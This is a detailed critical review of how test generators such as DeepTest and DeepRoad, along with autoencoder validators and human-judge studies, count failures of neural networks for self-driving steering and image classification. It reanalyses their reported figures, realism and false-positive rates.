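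The table also roughly shows how large the deviations were. When $\lambda$ goes from 5 to 10, fewer than 1% of the failures on single edits remain, so nearly all of them were just over the limit, where many deviations are probably harmless. For rain 9% remain, for fog 63% and for the search 73%. The networks' steering on many foggy and search-generated images was therefore far from the driver's. This could be due to a serious fault or to an image in which the road is hard to make out.

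### Fog on one network

| Source of reports | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 70.2% |
| Automated search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 12.9% |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 11.7% |
| Brightness, contrast, blur | 131 | 71 | 26 | 228 | 3.6% |
| Translation, scaling, shear, rotation | 21 | 58 | 23 | 102 | 1.6% |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 100% |

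The text of the paper swaps two of these figures, giving 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog. Two tables in the paper give 741 for rain and 4,448 for fog, and the text agrees with them a few lines later, where it gives Chauffeur 650 failures in rain. Anyone who quotes the swapped figures will wrongly conclude that most of the failures occurred in rain. The text also gives 821 for the search instead of 820.

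Fog on Rambo accounts for 4,112 reports, or 65% of the total. The single affine edits, the group most likely to have a wrong expected angle, account for only 102, so the total would still be 6,237 if all of them were false. The total depends mainly on whether the Photoshop weather is acceptable as a test. Without fog it falls to 1,891, and without fog and rain it falls to 1,150. Excluding the search as well, whose images can accumulate edits, leaves 330. These subtractions don't estimate how many reports are false, because an unrealistic picture can still reveal a real weakness in a network.

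Rambo was the most accurate of the three networks on ordinary frames, so its result in fog needs an explanation. Its tight tolerance explains part of the result, since $\lambda$ would have to be 20 to allow Rambo the same deviation as Epoch, and the published counts stop at 10. But tolerance can't explain all of it, because fog still produces 2,801 failures at $\lambda = 10$. At least 2,465 of those must be Rambo's, since Chauffeur and Epoch together had only 336 at the stricter $\lambda = 5$.

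Rambo may fail on low-contrast images, which would be a real fault worth reporting. Or, because it takes differences between frames as its input, it may have processed the fog layer as movement. Tian and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Whatever the cause, the 4,112 reports probably amount to one discovery about one network, repeated over many frames.

### Counting images instead of faults

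Tian and colleagues don't state how many foggy and rainy images they tested, so readers can't convert the failure counts of 4,448 and 741 into failure rates.

If the images with single edits are the 70,000 from the coverage experiment, testing three networks on them took 210,000 runs, of which 330 (roughly 0.16%) ended in a report. The true rate is higher by an unknown amount because the filter removed some settings before the count.

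The search produced 1,339 images and 820 reports, a rate of 61%. For Rambo alone, the rate was 77%. These rates could equally mean that the search is very good at finding faults or that repeated edits had made the images hard to steer by. Rambo's 864 images may also represent only 288 tests, with three frames saved per test. In that case, its 666 reports must count frames. If each failed test was counted three times, Rambo failed 222 tests, and the search total falls from 820 to 376.

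The seed images are less varied than one would expect of 1,000 images. Tian and colleagues write that they picked them at random from the test set, but ARiSE-Lab's script for Chauffeur takes 1,000 consecutive frames, numbers 2,100 to 3,099 of the recording, and saves the results in a file with "70000_images" in its name. Du and colleagues give frame counts and video lengths for the training data that work out to about 20 frames per second for each camera. At that rate, 1,000 frames cover about 50 seconds of driving. The search script for Chauffeur takes every tenth frame from the same stretch of road.

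Frames a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. If the network misjudges a bend for one second, that mistake can produce 20 reports for every edit setting. The published results may have come from a different version of the script, but if they came from this one, the single-edit and search results for Chauffeur cover less than a minute of driving.

Some seed images are also much more likely than others to cause errors under natural variations such as rotation, as Tian and a co-worker found in a follow-up project on nine image classifiers and three driving networks. A few error-prone images could therefore account for much of a failure count. Tian and colleagues call the 6,339 behaviours "unique", but they don't define the word or report how many different seed images produced them.

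### The authors' manual check

Tian and colleagues checked the reported failures by eye and found 130 false positives (2.1% of the total). They conclude that DeepTest finds errors "with low false positives".

| Source of reports | Reports | Judged false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Automated search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
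| All | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

The overall share of false reports is low mainly because most of the reports come from fog. The share varies a good deal among the smaller groups. The team judged 11 of Rambo's 27 rain reports (41%) to be false, but none of Epoch's 264 reports from fog, rain and the search.

Tian and colleagues count a report as a false positive if the output was safe, usually because the deviation was harmless. The term doesn't cover a dangerous output on an image that should never have been in the test. If the search turns a frame almost black and the network steers 20° to the right, the report counts as correct because the output is unsafe, even though no driver could have told where the road went. The same applies if a network swerves on simulated fog that looks nothing like real fog. The 2.1% therefore doesn't measure how many images were invalid, and the number of false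 failure reports could be much higher.

The order of the false-positive shares supports this reading. The share is lowest for fog, although its realism is disputed, and highest for single edits. This is roughly what we would expect if the check detected small deviations, since nearly all the failures on single edits were close to the limit and most of those in fog were far beyond it. The search fits the pattern less well because its deviations were large but its share of false positives was still fairly high.

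In some of the 130, such as Epoch's output on the frame shifted by 50 pixels, the expected angle may have been wrong. The paper doesn't separate these from harmless deviations.

Measuring how many images were invalid would require judges independent of the team, who would look at each altered image without seeing the network's output and state whether they could steer by it and within what range of angles. The four authors instead reviewed the results of their own tool. They acknowledge that the check is "by definition, subjective and approximate", and report that all of them looked at the images and agreed on the false positives. They don't report how often they disagreed at first, or what they counted as safe, which would depend on the car's speed and how long the error lasted.

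A stricter or more lenient standard of safety could change the result considerably. If the tolerance was about 3.4°, one would expect many reports of harmless, single-frame deviations of 4° or 5°. A false-positive rate of 2.1% is easier to believe with a tolerance of 13.7°. This is weak evidence that Tian and colleagues used the printed figure in their rule, but a strict standard of safety would explain the low rate just as well.

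DeepTest gives a second argument that the failures are real. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the reported images and 0.035 on the corresponding seeds, a statistically significant difference. But the rule selects images because their error is large, so their average error should be large too. The comparison also doesn't show whether the images were valid.

Besides their reservation about the realism of the rain and fog, Tian and colleagues write that their transformations may not cover all realistic cases. They did not adjust the total for either limitation, and the abstract still lists rain and fog among the "realistic driving conditions". They also tested only steering, so even perfectly realistic images would have tested only part of driving.

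## DeepRoad's generated rain and snow, and the failures it reported

Zhang and colleagues considered DeepTest's Photoshop weather unrealistic, so they built DeepRoad, which generates weather with a neural network trained on real footage. They ran it on three networks from the Udacity challenge and reported thousands of "inconsistent behaviors" in generated snow and rain. At the strictest threshold, 72% of these reports come from one network, Autumn. Its count in rain is 5,279 at every threshold from 10° to 40°, which ordinary steering errors would be very unlikely to produce.

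### A weather generator trained on two videos

Nobody has matching photographs of the Udacity roads in sunshine and in snow, so a network cannot learn the difference from pairs. DeepRoad therefore uses UNIT, a method for translating pictures from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. UNIT assumes that a sunny picture and a snowy picture of the same scene can be described by the same compact list of numbers, called a latent code.

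Each collection gets an encoder, which turns a picture into a code, and a generator, which turns a code back into a picture. To make snow, DeepRoad passes a sunny frame $i$ through the sunny encoder $E_1$ and hands the resulting code to the snow generator $G_2$:

$$\tau(i) = G_2(E_1(i))$$

Training reduces three kinds of error, or loss. The first is the difference between a picture and the copy produced by the encoder and generator for its own collection. The second involves a discriminator, an extra network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. The third, called cycle consistency, is the difference between a sunny frame and the result of translating it into snow and back.

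None of these losses directly measures whether the road still bends the same way. Cycle consistency discourages the generator from removing the road, because converting the snowy image back to the original would then fail. But the generator could in principle shift the road sideways when adding snow, and the loss would stay low as long as the reverse conversion shifted it back. DeepRoad's rule is valid only if the road stays in the same place in the snowy image.

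Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from a 29-minute YouTube video and 1,000 frames of hard rain from a 69-minute one. They shrank all images to 320 by 240 pixels and manually removed the frames that showed moving windscreen wipers. They identify both videos in an earlier version of the paper. The snow video shows a drive through Greenville, North Carolina, at 7 a.m. on 4 January 2018, and the rain video is titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR".

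The generator learned each kind of weather from only one video, so it could not separate the weather from that video's other distinguishing features, such as the camera, the scenery and the time of day. Zhang and colleagues mention approvingly that one of their snowy pictures has a dark sky and light in front of the car. The snow video was filmed around sunrise, so the generator may have learned dim light and headlights along with the snow. If a network fails on that picture, the darkness could be the cause.

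### Counting changes of more than 10 degrees

DeepRoad runs a network on each sunny frame and on its generated version, and reports an inconsistency when the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold. Zhang and colleagues counted the reports for thresholds of 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°. DeepRoad doesn't use the human driver's angle, so unlike DeepTest, it doesn't report an error that a network had already made on the sunny frame. It also uses the same threshold for every network. Both differences make its counts better suited to comparing networks, but DeepRoad passes a network that makes the same error on both frames.

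| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |
| Both | All three | 23,453 | 19,368 | 17,922 | 16,256 |

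Autumn's share of the total rises from 72% at 10° to 95% at 40°.

The doubt about what DeepTest's degrees measure also applies to DeepRoad. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, adopted Tian and colleagues' scale of 25° to either side, but could not find the unit stated anywhere else. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) treats the same labels as steering-wheel angles in radians. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at degrees. A change of 40° is most of the way from full left to full right on Tian and colleagues' scale. If the labels are steering-wheel angles, the same change turns the front wheels of a typical car by less than 3°, although at 72 km/h that would still carry the car about three metres sideways within a second.

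If the first scale is right, even the 10° threshold is loose. Ul Haq and colleagues treat angles above 3° as bends in the road, and the driver's typical angle, calculated from Du and colleagues' figures, is about 5°. A network that returned 0° for every snowy frame, regardless of the road, would therefore pass on most of them.

This matters for Rwightman, which Zhang and colleagues call the most consistent of the three. They argue that DeepRoad can measure how robust different networks are. Rwightman's low counts may well mean that it copes with snow, but they could also mean that it reacts weakly to what is in the picture. Its design is not public, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely its output on the generated frames matched the human driver's steering.

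### Autumn's 5,279 reports in rain

Raising the threshold from 10° to 40° removes 87% of Chauffeur's reports in snow and 90% in rain, and all of Rwightman's reports in rain. It removes 12% of Autumn's reports in snow and none in rain.

The share of rainy frames that failed is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues do not state which test episodes they used for each row of results. They list two sunny episodes, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. The snow row must include the longer one, because DeepRoad reported more failures for Autumn in snow than the shorter one has frames. The rain row could come from either or both.

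| Frames tested | Number of frames | Autumn's failures in snow | Autumn's failures in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter episode | 5,614 | impossible | 94% |
| Longer episode | 15,212 | 76% | 35% |
| Both | 20,826 | 56% | 25% |

Nothing in the paper confirms the figure of 94%, which comes from dividing 5,279 by 5,614. If the rain and snow rows come from different episodes, their counts aren't comparable.

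In all three cases, at least 335 frames stayed within 10°, and the rest all went past 40°. If Autumn's errors grew with the heaviness of the rain or the sharpness of the bend, some frames should have produced a change of 15° or 30°. The gap suggests a cause that was either present or absent in each frame. Zhang and colleagues may have run only 5,279 rainy frames, with Autumn failing on all of them.

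Most of Autumn's reports in snow, 10,239 of them, involve deviations above 40°. Another 1,149 lie between 30° and 40°, 214 between 20° and 30°, and only 33 between 10° and 20°. This is the reverse of Chauffeur's pattern, in which small deviations are the most common. It would be expected if Autumn returned nearly the same extreme angle for every snowy frame that failed, so that the difference varied only with the angle it predicted for the sunny version. Since Autumn's predictions on sunny frames are mostly within a few degrees of zero, that extreme angle would usually be outside the car's steering range on the 25° scale.

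A network that has broken down completely could behave like this, as could a healthy network that receives damaged input, or the network could be broken and the input damaged. For example, the generated pictures might have reached Autumn with pixel values between 0 and 1 when its program expected 0 to 255. The generated rain might also flicker from frame to frame, as the discussion of motion inputs suggested. Because Autumn steers by optical flow, that flicker could make its input nonsense even though each picture looks like rain. A copying mistake is also possible, and DeepTest's table of counts seems to contain one. The same four figures appear in the earlier version of the DeepRoad paper, and neither version comments on the repetition.

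Under either explanation, the 5,279 reports look like one event counted once per frame. DeepTest's total had the same weakness, since most of it came from Rambo in fog. Rambo also computes its input from consecutive frames, so both tools reported the most failures for a network of that type.

### The explanation from missing history

Zhang and colleagues offer a different reason for Autumn's high counts. They suggest that it may perform badly in some scenes because it is a purely convolutional network which, unlike a recurrent one, processes only the current input and does not use "history information". Chauffeur, which is recurrent, has far fewer reports.

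The idea is reasonable, since a network with memory could rely on earlier frames when one is hard to read. But Autumn's optical flow already contains some history, because computing it requires the previous frame. Chauffeur is also the only network in the comparison known to be recurrent. Epoch processes one frame at a time, yet it had 64 failures in DeepTest's rain while Chauffeur had 650, though Epoch's tolerance was also wider. A lack of memory would not explain why Autumn's deviations in rain are all above 40°.

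Ul Haq and colleagues tested both Autumn and Chauffeur and did not find a gap like the one in DeepRoad's table. On the real, sunny test video, Autumn's average error was 0.034 (0.85° on the 25° scale) and Chauffeur's was 0.055 (1.4°). They then built matching sunny scenes in a driving simulator. Autumn's average error on the simulated frames was within 2.5° of its error on the real ones in 96.7% of the 92 comparisons, compared with 68.5% for Chauffeur. So artificial images don't generally make Autumn much less accurate. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that its preprocessing makes it less sensitive to differences in texture.

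Ul Haq and colleagues also ran both networks on 50 simulated scenarios that could include rain, snow and fog. Each network kept its average error below 2.5° in 26 of them. If missing history made Autumn fail in bad weather, it should have done worse than Chauffeur here. The result is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't separate the scenarios by weather and the simulator's rain may be milder than DeepRoad's. But a simulator draws the same falling rain from one frame to the next, whereas DeepRoad translates each frame separately. The difference between the two tests' results is therefore consistent with a problem in Autumn's motion input.

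Loss of colour is an unlikely cause. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), a later version of the same study, converting the real test frames to black and white changed the networks' steering by no more than 0.006° on average.

A tester can run a quick check with UNIT itself by passing a sunny frame through the sunny encoder and then the sunny generator, which produces a generated picture with no change of weather. A network that fails on these pictures is reacting to traces of the generator, while failures only on the rainy pictures point to something in the rain. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a run. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) says that DeepRoad's code was not available, so outsiders would have to rebuild the tool to try it.

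### Realism judged from sample pictures

Zhang and colleagues write that their snowy and rainy scenes "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones". As evidence, they print sample pictures near screenshots from the YouTube videos so that readers can compare them. No panel of judges tried to tell the generated pictures from real ones. They call this visual comparison "less objective". They considered the Inception Score, an automatic measure of picture quality, but cite later work that found it gave no useful guidance for comparing generative models.

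Zhang and colleagues say DeepRoad's samples look more like real weather than DeepTest's overlays do, and some details support this. The rainy pictures, for example, are slightly blurred, like the real rain footage. But a few samples can't show how often the generator goes wrong across thousands of frames, and readers don't know how the researchers chose them.

Zhang and colleagues concede that the generator sometimes leaves out objects such as trees or cars, which could make the metamorphic test invalid. If a parked car disappears, a driver no longer needs to steer around it, and the seed's angle is wrong for the new picture. On a motorway this would seldom change the correct angle by more than 10°, so missing cars probably explain few of the reports. Losing the edge of the road would be worse, because a driver might then have no way to tell where to steer.

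Heavy snow can cause a false failure report even when the generator makes no mistake. Real snow covers lane markings, and drivers slow down and follow the tyre tracks of the car in front. The generator may paint an even white surface with no tracks, which is realistic enough but leaves the lane's position to be guessed. DeepRoad still requires the model to steer as it did in the sunny image. Stocco and colleagues object more generally to rules of this kind. They argue that the best steering angle for a new scene is usually unknown, and that even if it were known, nobody could say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. They would instead judge whether a whole series of predictions takes the car off the road.

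Tian and colleagues inspected their failures and reported 130 false positives, though they defined the term narrowly. Zhang and colleagues give no count of false reports. They describe an inconsistency more cautiously, saying it "may indicate" a problem with correctness or robustness, but they also write that a network like Autumn could crash into the kerb or oncoming cars in rain or snow.

### A validator that rejects rain and snow

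The second half of DeepRoad is its validator, which rejects images unlike the training data so that the driver can take over. Zhang and colleagues base this on learning theory, which promises low error only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They can't calculate the probability of a picture directly, so they use distance instead:

1. VGGNet, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs, converts each picture into numbers that describe its content and its style. The style numbers record which visual features tend to occur together, which captures texture.
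2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces these numbers to three, so each picture becomes a point in three-dimensional space.
3. The validator measures the distances from the new picture to 600 randomly chosen training pictures and averages the 100 smallest.
4. It rejects the picture if this average is above a threshold.

With the threshold at 2.5, the validator rejected 100% of real rain pictures, 85% of real snow pictures and 21% of sunny ones. Raw pixels were not enough to separate these pictures from the training data, because without VGGNet's features the points for sunny, rainy and snowy pictures all overlapped with it.

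These percentages come from a small experiment. Zhang and colleagues seem to have picked 2.5 after looking at the distances for the same pictures, and they list only one rain video and one snow video. A validator that only detected a change of camera would have scored just as well. Their method also compresses the new pictures and the training pictures together, so a picture's position, and possibly whether it is judged valid, depends on which other pictures are in the batch.

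DeepRoad therefore rejects rain and snow as invalid inputs, but also counts a network's failures in generated rain and snow as evidence against the network. These two functions serve different purposes, so a car could sensibly use both. Autumn's failures in rain are a good reason to hand control back to the driver when rain starts. Confusion arises only if someone takes the validator's rejection of an image to mean that the image is unfit as a test. If the validator were used to filter test images and rejected generated rain as it rejects real rain, it would remove all 6,645 rain reports at the 10° threshold without anyone checking whether the road was visible in any frame.

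Once developers add rainy drives to the training set, a rainy photograph is no longer out of distribution, even though it is no easier for a driver to steer by. Whether it is a fair test depends partly on the system's requirements, which cannot be determined from the photograph's distance from the training data. If the car is meant to hand over control in rain, a failure on a rainy frame mainly shows what would happen if the validator missed the rain.

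Zhang and colleagues ran the validator only on real pictures, to be sure that the inputs were authentic. Running it on the generated images too would have helped test their realism. If the validator rejected nearly all the generated rain, as it did the real rain, that would be some evidence that VGGNet represents the two similarly. If it accepted much of the generated rain, those images would be closer to the sunny training frames than real rain is, and the claim of realism would be harder to defend.

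Distance from the training data is also a weak guide to when a network will fail. Stocco and colleagues rebuilt DeepRoad's validator from its description, gave it five times as many training pictures, and tested it in a simulator with rain, snow, fog and darkness. They wanted a warning several seconds before a car crashed or left the road. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms in normal conditions, the validator gave a warning in 172 of 526 dangerous stretches (33%), compared with 77% for their own method, which was based on autoencoders. In *DeepGuard* (2021), another competing monitor also outperformed DeepRoad in simulation. Stocco and colleagues had a rival tool to promote and their rebuilt version may differ from the original, but it gave false alarms as well as missing real danger. In the altered conditions, 88% of its alarms were not followed by a crash or departure from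 the road in the period they checked.

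## What validators and human judges found in generated tests

Several teams have measured how many generated tests are invalid, but they used image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. None of the percentages of invalid tests below comes from DeepTest's or DeepRoad's driving images. Most come from pictures of digits, where the right answer is one of ten labels rather than a range of steering angles. A separate study of neuron coverage includes driving networks. The classifier studies still matter for driving tests because automated validators and human judges assessed the same pictures and often disagreed.

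### A validator built from an autoencoder

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked the output of three test generators. DeepXplore changes a picture's brightness, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels (occlusion) or alters small squares (blackout). DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepConcolic borrows from symbolic execution, a technique that works out which inputs would run a new part of a program. All three look for pictures that make a network fail and raise its neuron coverage. The team ran them on eight classifiers, four that read handwritten digits from MNIST (70,000 greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels) and four that read house numbers from SVHN (small colour photographs).

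Their validator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It scores a picture $x$ in four steps:

1. The encoder turns $x$ into a short list of numbers, each with a mean and a spread.
2. The program draws a random code $z$ from that distribution.
3. The decoder turns $z$ into a prediction for every pixel, again with a mean $\mu_{\hat{x}}$ and a spread $\sigma_{\hat{x}}$.
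4. The program calculates how probable the original picture is under that prediction, $p(x \mid \mu_{\hat{x}}, \sigma_{\hat{x}})$.

An autoencoder trained only on digits should reconstruct digits well and other things badly, so a low reconstruction probability suggests that an image is unlike the training data. Dola and colleagues treat such an image as invalid. DeepRoad's validator also treats images unlike the training data as invalid, but it measures distance differently.

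To choose a cut-off for the score, the team used a second dataset as examples of invalid pictures. For MNIST this was FashionMNIST, which shows clothes in the same format, and for the house numbers in SVHN it was CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. They scored both datasets in each pair, tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which is high only if few valid or invalid pictures are misclassified. The F-measure was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, out of a maximum of 1.

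This shows that the validator can distinguish a digit from a shirt. But a generated test is usually a damaged digit, which lies somewhere between the two, and the procedure never checks which side of the cut-off it should fall on.

On average the validator rejected 42% of the generated tests, and in the worst case it rejected all of them. The rate varied widely, as the results for the four MNIST networks show. The last column shows the results of repeating the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates a picture's probability directly.

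| Tests for MNIST networks | Invalid according to the autoencoder | Invalid according to PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, brightness | 94%, 63% and twice under 1% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth | all |
| DeepConcolic | all | all |

With the brightness edit, 94% of the tests generated for one network were invalid, compared with almost none for another. DeepXplore keeps changing a picture until the networks' outputs differ, so the picture changes little if a network fails early. The share of invalid tests therefore depends on both the edit and the network under test.

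DeepConcolic has the worst result in the headline, at 100%. It started from a single seed image and ran for up to 12 hours, so that figure describes variations on very few pictures. No human judges looked at the generated images in any of these studies.

The number of DLFuzz tests rejected as invalid depends heavily on the validator. The autoencoder and PixelCNN++ both separate MNIST from FashionMNIST with an F-measure of 0.99, but PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's digits and the autoencoder rejected fewer than half. For the fourth network, the autoencoder rejected under 1%. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of invalid tests is sensitive to the model used for validation, and for DLFuzz on MNIST the results differ so much that a tester can learn little from either figure.

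### Building the validator into the search

Dola and colleagues also proposed a repair. DeepXplore changes a picture step by step in whatever direction most increases its objective, a score that rewards failures and coverage. They added the reconstruction probability to that score:

$$\text{new objective} = \text{old objective} + \lambda \, p(x \mid \mu_{\hat{x}}, \sigma_{\hat{x}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the validator's score counts. The search keeps a picture only if the network fails on it and its reconstruction probability is above the cut-off. Starting from 200 seed images, this version found 5.6 times as many valid tests for the MNIST networks as the original DeepXplore and 1.6 times as many for the SVHN networks. The average time to produce one valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

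In these results, "valid" means that the autoencoder accepted the picture. The search was optimising for the autoencoder's score, so this test of the repair is circular. Such a search may find readable digits, or it may find pictures that the autoencoder wrongly accepts, and only another judge could tell which. The team didn't report scores from PixelCNN++ or from people for the repaired tests.

### What 220 people saw

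Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge whether inputs from five test generators were valid. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter a picture's pixels, while the other three redraw the picture. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations do this by changing the internal numbers of a generative model, and DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves and moves their control points. Each tool produced 100 failing tests for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from seeds showing the digit 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all from the class "pizza".

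The 220 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two judges saw each picture and either chose a label or answered that it showed no digit, house number or real-world object. Each survey included one picture with an obvious answer, and the team dropped anyone who got it wrong. The team also discarded any picture that only one of its two judges found valid.

A reported failure is genuine only if people can read the picture and it still shows what the seed showed. The share of genuine failures is therefore the product of two measured shares:

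$$P(\text{genuine}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{label kept} \mid \text{valid})$$

The last two columns of the table show the results of this formula, first for the pictures on which the judges agreed and then for all pictures, where each disagreement counts as not genuine.

| Dataset | Tool | Valid | Label kept | Genuine, judges agreed | Genuine, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% | 69% |
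| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% | 56% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% | 41% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% | 35% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% | 28% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
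| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the false reports come from changed labels, not unreadable pictures. People could read 90% of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9% of those readable images still showed a 5. The judges saw one of the others as a 1. If the network also answered 1, it was right, but the tool logged a failure because the expected label was still 5. DeepTest's shifted frames have the same problem, since a network that responds correctly to the shift can break the rule.

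The formula may be too strict on these pictures. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network answers 7, the network is wrong under either label. Riccio and Tonella don't report how often this happened, so some failures the table leaves out could be real errors.

Some of the label changes attributed to the tools may also be the judges' mistakes. DLFuzz's noise is meant to be almost invisible, and it left 99% of labels intact on MNIST, yet it appears to have changed half of them on SVHN. Part of that apparent change is more likely due to people misreading blurry photographs 32 pixels wide, some of which include digits from the neighbouring house number. Showing the judges the unaltered seeds would have settled this, but the paper reports no such baseline. The judges also disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the SVHN pictures. Those were presumably the hardest ones,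 so discarding them makes the tools look better, as the drop from 61% to 41% for DeepXplore shows.

The ImageNet results are the least reliable in the table. Even where all 20 pictures were readable, the true invalid rate could be as high as about 14%. For Sinvad, the judges agreed on only 10 pictures and found 6 of them valid, so the true valid share could be from about 26% to 88%. "Pizza" was also easy to choose because it was one of only four possible answers. Every figure in the table covers a single class, and other classes may give different results. For example, a 5 may turn into another digit more easily than a 1 does.

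### How often the validators agreed with people

Riccio and Tonella ran two automated validators on the same pictures: the autoencoder of Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle, the autoencoder-based monitor that Stocco and colleagues built to predict misbehaviour in driving. SelfOracle doesn't need a second dataset because it fits a statistical curve to the reconstruction errors on the training pictures and sets the cut-off where a chosen share of ordinary pictures, 0.01% in this study, would raise a false alarm.

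Averaged over the three datasets, the validators agreed with the human judges in 78% of cases, which the paper describes as a good match. A program that accepted every picture would have agreed with the judges more often, because they found most of the pictures valid. Its agreement would have been about 96% on MNIST, 81% on SVHN and 88% on ImageNet, an average of 88%.

Among the pictures on which the two human judges agreed, the validator of Dola and colleagues rejected 256, but the judges could read 216 of these. It also accepted 55 of the 95 pictures that the judges found invalid. SelfOracle rejected fewer readable pictures (107 of its 136 rejections) but accepted more of the invalid ones (66 of the 95).

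DeepXplore's MNIST pictures were the worst case, with agreement of 11%:

| DeepXplore's MNIST tests | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder of Dola and colleagues: accepted | 10 | 18 |
| Autoencoder of Dola and colleagues: rejected | 65 | 0 |

A tester who used the validator as a filter would have kept all 18 invalid pictures and thrown away most of the valid pictures (65).

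Riccio and Tonella trace the rejected digits to their background. Every picture in MNIST has a perfectly black background, and DeepXplore's edits often leave it slightly grey. People ignore this, but the reconstruction probability doesn't. Leaving out a constant term, each pixel lowers the logarithm of the score by

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This example uses made-up but plausible numbers, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The decoder predicts a black background pixel with little uncertainty, so $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.05$. Noise that raises the pixel to 0.15 adds a penalty of 4.5, or 2,700 over 600 background pixels. Erasing 30 pixels from the digit itself, where the decoder predicts 0.9 with a spread of 0.3, also adds 4.5 per pixel, for a total of 135. The noisy digit is still readable, but its penalty is twenty times that of the digit with a piece missing.

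The 18 unreadable pictures are harder to explain. DeepXplore's brightness edit turned some seeds almost completely black or white. An almost black picture may score well because most of an MNIST picture is black, but that wouldn't explain the white ones.

On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every picture, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learned to rebuild almost any local texture, even when the textures don't form an object. Because the validators accepted everything, their 87% agreement with people is the share of pictures that people found valid.

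The judges and validators disagreed in a different way about DeepJanus's house numbers, which the tool draws as black-and-white outlines that look nothing like photographs. The judges agreed on 76 pictures and could read 46 of them. The two validators together accepted only one picture, which the judges had found invalid. A validator that compares pictures with the training data reacts to how realistic a picture looks as well as to whether it is readable.

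### What is left of the 42%

The 42% is best read as the share of tests that one autoencoder classified as unlike the training data. It does not measure how many tests a person could not read, but human judgments are available for comparison for two of the three tools.

| Tests | Autoencoder: invalid | People: invalid | People: not a genuine failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 65% | 19% | 25% |
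| DLFuzz, MNIST | 63% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 49% | 23% | 39% |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 0% | 4% | 52% |
| Average | 44% | 12% | 29% |

The autoencoder's average in this later study, 44%, is close to the original 42%, but people judged only about 12% of the same tools' pictures invalid. This suggests that the unreadable share for DeepXplore and DLFuzz is closer to 10% than to 40%. It isn't a proper correction of the 42%, because the later study used one network per dataset and one digit, and it left out DeepConcolic, whose tests might really be unreadable.

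The remaining failures can still be false. Counting changed labels as well raises the share of false reports to 29%, and most of these pictures are not the ones the autoencoder rejected. In the clearest example, DLFuzz on SVHN, the autoencoder accepted all 100 pictures, but the judges found about half of the reported failures to be false. No validator of this type can detect a changed label, because a 5 that has turned into a clean 1 looks just like training data.

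### Newer generators that redraw the picture

For this reason, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues used no automated validators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). They relied on 364 human judges, again two per picture. The team includes Riccio and Stocco, so it is not independent of the earlier work. The generative models they compared were autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (the type DeepRoad uses) and diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps. The tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas.

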